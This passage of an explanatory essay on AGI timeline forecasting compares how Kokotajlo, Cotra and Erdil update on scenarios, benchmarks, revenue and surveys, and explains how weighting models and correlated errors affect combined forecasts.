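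Erdil's disagreement was of another kind. He said that if a model like Davidson's was basically right, he would end up agreeing with Cotra, but he gave only a 50% chance that it captured most of what mattered. If it didn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a long wait. Suppose a forecast like Cotra's gives 85% within 40 years. Erdil's median of 40 years then implies a chance of only 15% in the cases where the model is wrong:

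0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 15% = 50%

Most of the 27-year gap between Cotra's and Erdil's forecasts therefore came from how much each trusted the model. Better measurements of chips or algorithms would do little to close it.

They also allowed for delays differently. Kokotajlo added about three years for unforeseen problems, and he thought the other two were multiplying the whole expected wait by some factor. He argued that people underestimate how long a project will take when they imagine its steps, but that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law for that reason. This is a fair defence of extrapolating a trend, but it doesn't cover the period between the end of the trend and an AI that can replace an employee, because forecasters still have to imagine that period step by step.

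### How the same events would move them

Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario that ended with superintelligent AGI in the third quarter of 2026. All three forecasters gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 after each stage of the scenario.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a larger model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
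| 2. Late 2024: a general assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a larger model again, decent at some games on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Late 2025: AI researchers about twice as productive with AI's help | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research inside one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Up to stage 4, the odds rise ninefold for Kokotajlo, twelvefold for Cotra and about sevenfold for Erdil. They agreed fairly well about how strong this evidence would be, and their answers stayed far apart because they started far apart. But stage 5 roughly doubles the others' odds and multiplies Erdil's by 44. He took it to mean that AI was running the whole company, which he would already call AGI. He said he might not have changed his odds at all if AI had automated only the research.

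The scenario was a thought experiment, and Kokotajlo's median was about a year later than its timeline. In a much later comment on *AI Timelines*, he judged that events had reached roughly stage 4 of the scenario, a few months behind schedule.

In Erdil's own median scenario, AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and individual AI companies would earn around $30 billion a year after ten. AI won the medal in less than two years. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, two and a half years after the exchange. Revenue was one of Erdil's main reasons for cutting his median from 40 years to 30 in a later comment. He didn't cut it further because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected.

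Cotra moved her dates too, because AI agents' scores on tasks lasting a few hours had risen almost twice as fast as she expected. But she had again overestimated how useful AI would be to people other than programmers. She had expected that by then an agent would be able to book her flights and shop for her. She said her dates would have matched Kokotajlo's if such an agent had also arrived.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also looked for an event that would show which of them was right. Kokotajlo, who doesn't code, had many ideas for machine learning experiments, and they asked when AI would be able to build and run most of them for him. By Kokotajlo's account, he expected this within four years, by late 2027, and Erdil didn't expect it within 15. AI now writes much of the code inside AI companies, so Kokotajlo will probably be right about this.

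### Good scores and unfinished work

The most important question that the trends leave open is how far skill on tests carries over to useful work. Cotra's missing travel agent is one example. Wiblin describes two tests of office work with very different results. In GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, graders preferred a human's answer to one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. AA-Briefcase covers a month of work in fields such as product management and requires a model to sort through thousands of messy files and balance competing demands. Fable did many specific things well but completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

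A high score on well-specified tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will do on a long and messy project. The GDPval score may also be too high, because AI graders judged the recent answers and human graders might have rated them lower. However, completing everything in a month's work is a demanding standard.

AI also struggles to run a business for months. Wiblin cites two businesses that the company Andon Labs put under AI management. A café in Stockholm sold about $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries in its first two months, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Both AI managers handled daily operations tolerably but did little strategic planning. Many new cafés run by people also lose money, so it may be more surprising that these businesses worked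 at all.

A developer can train AI intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code with tests, because the system gets quick feedback on every attempt. Feedback on other work, such as running a café, is slow and ambiguous. Nobody knows how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks, or whether the performance gap between the two is closing or widening. If it is closing, extrapolations from coding give roughly the right date for most office work. If it is widening, AI could be superhuman at coding for years while remaining mediocre at management.

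Reliability complicates the extrapolation further. Wiblin reports a METR rule of thumb that a model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A company can have the model retry the middle third until it succeeds, but still needs people for the tasks that the model always fails.

### Which comes first, faster research or a changed economy

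Kokotajlo expected AI companies to use AI systems as engineers long before other firms did, and expected those systems to help improve themselves. On this view, AI progress speeds up while the economy still looks normal. Erdil thinks progress can't accelerate much until AI has automated a large part of the economy, because better AI needs more chips and data, which only a much larger economy can supply.

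Several people have argued that the need to learn from real-world use also limits how fast AI can improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that systems such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before developers can fix them. Collecting those failures takes time, and many people don't want to be test subjects. This argument is stronger for products that can hurt someone or lose money than for AI research, where a failed experiment mostly wastes computing time.

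When comparing forecast dates, it matters which milestone a forecaster expects first. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060. Around the time he gave that forecast, he expected AI to be able to do all remote work by around 2045. Reporting only the first date would make him look at least a decade more sceptical about the technology than he is.

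#### Distrust of unprecedented events

Habryka also asked when humanity would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so reaching it in 20 years would require a doubling every two years. One commenter calculated that world energy use had taken about a century to grow tenfold and had never doubled in less than about 18 years.

Erdil is suspicious of any argument for a conclusion like this because he thinks somebody could tell an equally compelling story for the opposite, and he doesn't trust himself to judge which is better. For example, he once thought the evolution anchor was a solid upper bound on the training requirement. He later noticed that people can only exist to ask the question on a planet where evolution succeeded, so evolution might have needed unusually little computation here. When he worked through the details, the correction turned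 out not to matter, but he had missed it at first.

Kokotajlo thought that building models and arguing over them was a much better guide than a general distrust of wild conclusions. Recent events don't clearly favour either approach. Such distrust would have produced very bad forecasts about mathematics in 2026 but good forecasts of economic growth.

### Whether shared evidence would produce agreement

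In its 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would believe after various hypothetical results. The main event was a threefold acceleration, defined as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the factor it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
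|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The gap between the superforecasters and the experts on acceleration nearly disappears when both groups assume the result about month-long projects, and all of the change comes from the superforecasters. The experts hardly changed their forecasts, which is odd because the assumption should make acceleration noticeably more likely unless they already expected it to hold. The explanation may be that a median of eight people's forecasts is unreliable.

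The experts and superforecasters both thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose machine learning problems take about a day, because many of them already expected this to happen by 2027. The experts considered acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

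The extreme effects included world energy use halving or doubling within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. This gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The two groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions, but from very different starting points. If evidence tripled everyone's odds, a forecaster at 18% would move to 40% and one at 0.5% would move to 1.5%. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI had arrived, and they doubted that AGI would transform energy use because of physical limits and human intervention.

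People can also give the same forecast for opposite reasons. In late 2025, LEAP asked its panel about AI research and the companies that do it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters gave similar numbers for most questions. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by 2030, up from 36 in 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 86. But some panelists attributed the construction and the high share prices to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn enough to justify them. A sudden fall in investment would surprise the second group but confirm what the first already believed, so people who agreed in 2025 could give very different forecasts a year later.

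They may also disagree about what a result means. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on hard programming problems, which equalled the median expert's forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the test's 15 problems. Four earlier models had between them already solved three of those five, so only two were new.

### The case for long timelines

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) makes the most detailed recent argument for late dates. It puts the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance within ten. Erdil extrapolates revenue, which he considers more reliable than impressions of how intelligent AI seems. He estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year, and assumes AI would earn the same amount if it did all their work. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach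 $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years.

Growth that fast usually slows down. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. Erdil therefore assumes that AI's growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, all seven take seven years at a constant growth rate but 26 years with Erdil's slowdown. With a slowdown of 10% per doubling, they would take about ten years.

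Erdil also expects AI to need enormous computing power to replace workers. If each human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the world's eight billion brains together perform roughly 10^25. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips could perform 4 × 10^21, about 2,000 times less. If the supply of AI chips kept growing 3.3× a year, it would match the brains' total in a little over six years. But at the recent rate of improvement in chips, yearly spending would have to rise about 160-fold, from $100 billion to $16 trillion. This supports Erdil's view that the current pace can't last unless the economy grows much larger first.

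The brain comparison is the weaker part of the argument. Remote workers are only a fraction of humanity, and if AI had to match only a tenth of the world's brains, the date would come nearly two years earlier at the same growth rate. Nobody knows whether AI will need more or less computation than a brain for the same work, and Cotra's anchors have long had a similar problem.

Some of Erdil's expectations have also fared badly. He observed that AI earned about $10,000 a year per high-end chip and that this had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, and he thought it might even fall by 2030. According to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the first half of 2026, while the world's AI computing capacity was tripling each year. Unless the two companies' share of that capacity rose a lot, their revenue per unit of computing grew by about 60% in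 six months. The cost of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip had also risen by half since December.

His other arguments have held up better. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months over the following decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He thought a researcher's job was harder to automate than it looked, and that experiments would hold AI researchers back. METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic in 2026 makes the first of these arguments less convincing, but a doubling is far from tenfold. By 2030, AI companies will also be using a large share of the world's chip and memory production, so they will no longer be able to grow by diverting production from phones and computers. If AI hasn't automated its own research by then, that limit is a good reason to expect slower progress.

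Even sceptics' forecasts have moved much earlier. Wiblin thought fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028 but saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He described the disagreement within the AI industry as one between people who expect superintelligence around 2028 and people who expect it in 15 to 25 years.

### Weighting models and judgements

Readers who find more than one of these views plausible can give each a weight. In its review of published forecasts, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to do so, and combined the models with a linear average:

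probability of TAI = Σ (weight of each model) × (probability if that model's assumptions are right)

The result depends heavily on whose weights one uses. The table applies this formula to the published probabilities for two respondents and for the average of all eight.

| Weights from | Cotra's model | Davidson's trials | Three other models | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
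| Respondent 3 | 83% | 8% | 8% | 41% | 69% |
| Average of eight | 50% | 28% | 22% | 29% | 51% |
| Respondent 5 | 14% | 43% | 43% | 16% | 33% |

Two colleagues at the same institute used the same five models, but their forecasts for 2050 differ by more than a factor of two. (Epoch AI's own averages were 27% and 54%, because it first fitted a curve to each forecast.) The formula assumes that one of the five models is right, because its weights must add up to 100%.

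Epoch AI pooled the judgements using the geometric mean of the odds, the rule described earlier for surveys. It treated the judgements as all-things-considered views, not as competing sets of assumptions. Their weighted median was 2045, compared with 2089 for the models. Averaging these two dates would count Cotra's model more than once, because some of the forecasters had relied on it.

The AI Futures Project also uses a weighted mixture of its three methods, with the most weight on coding uplift because its forecasters find it easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. They then adjust the mixture by judgement. A reader can work out what such an adjustment implies by treating it as another mixture. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This is what he would get if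 he gave the model a weight of 80% and an alternative view a weight of 20%, where the alternative gives about a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

Other weights would imply a different alternative, but writing the adjustment this way gives critics something definite to dispute. "Unknown unknowns" doesn't.

### Why agreement between methods can mislead

If several methods give the same date, it is tempting to become more confident in it. How much more depends on whether the methods tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that n forecasts are equally uncertain, each with a spread (standard deviation) of σ years, and that the correlation between any two forecasts' errors is ρ. The spread of their average is:

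σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

The table shows how much narrower the average is than a single forecast.

| Correlation of errors | Two forecasts | Three forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 42% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 18% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 7% | 11% |

Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 contain about as much information as 1.15 independent ones, and more forecasts of the same kind would add little.

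Correlated methods also agree more often when they are wrong. Suppose two methods each have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of four years. If the errors are independent, the two dates fall within a year of each other about 14% of the time. If the correlation is 0.8, they do about 31% of the time.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods had "independently" given him basically the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three methods himself. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 will tend to find parameters reasonable if they lead to about that date, even without doing the calculation.

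The methods also use the same model to convert a required level of ability into a date, so any error in that calculation moves all three dates together. Until August, the model assumed that AI was not yet speeding up research noticeably, and its creators realised that this would have made the dates too early. Such errors can be large. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that earlier modelling changes pushed back the forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, and that these changes moved the forecast more than new evidence did.

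Nobody has measured the correlation between the three methods' errors. If the correlation is around 0.8, Kokotajlo was justified in narrowing his forecast by about 7%, compared with 42% if the methods had been independent. Being "slightly" more confident is consistent with the smaller figure, so the problem is mostly his use of the word "independently". He also cited the pace of events in *AI 2027* as another method that agreed, but he had helped write that scenario.

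Different people's forecasts are probably correlated too. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) traced the published forecasts of well-known forecasters and the Metaculus community. Most moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier, and several others moved later. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. It's reasonable for good forecasters to move together in response to the same news, but if they have all misread it, averaging their dates won't correct the error.

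A stronger check would use different people as well as different methods. Erdil could choose the parameters for the uplift method, for example, and Kokotajlo could decide how quickly revenue growth slows in Erdil's extrapolation. If their dates were still close, that would be much better evidence than one forecaster getting similar dates from three methods.
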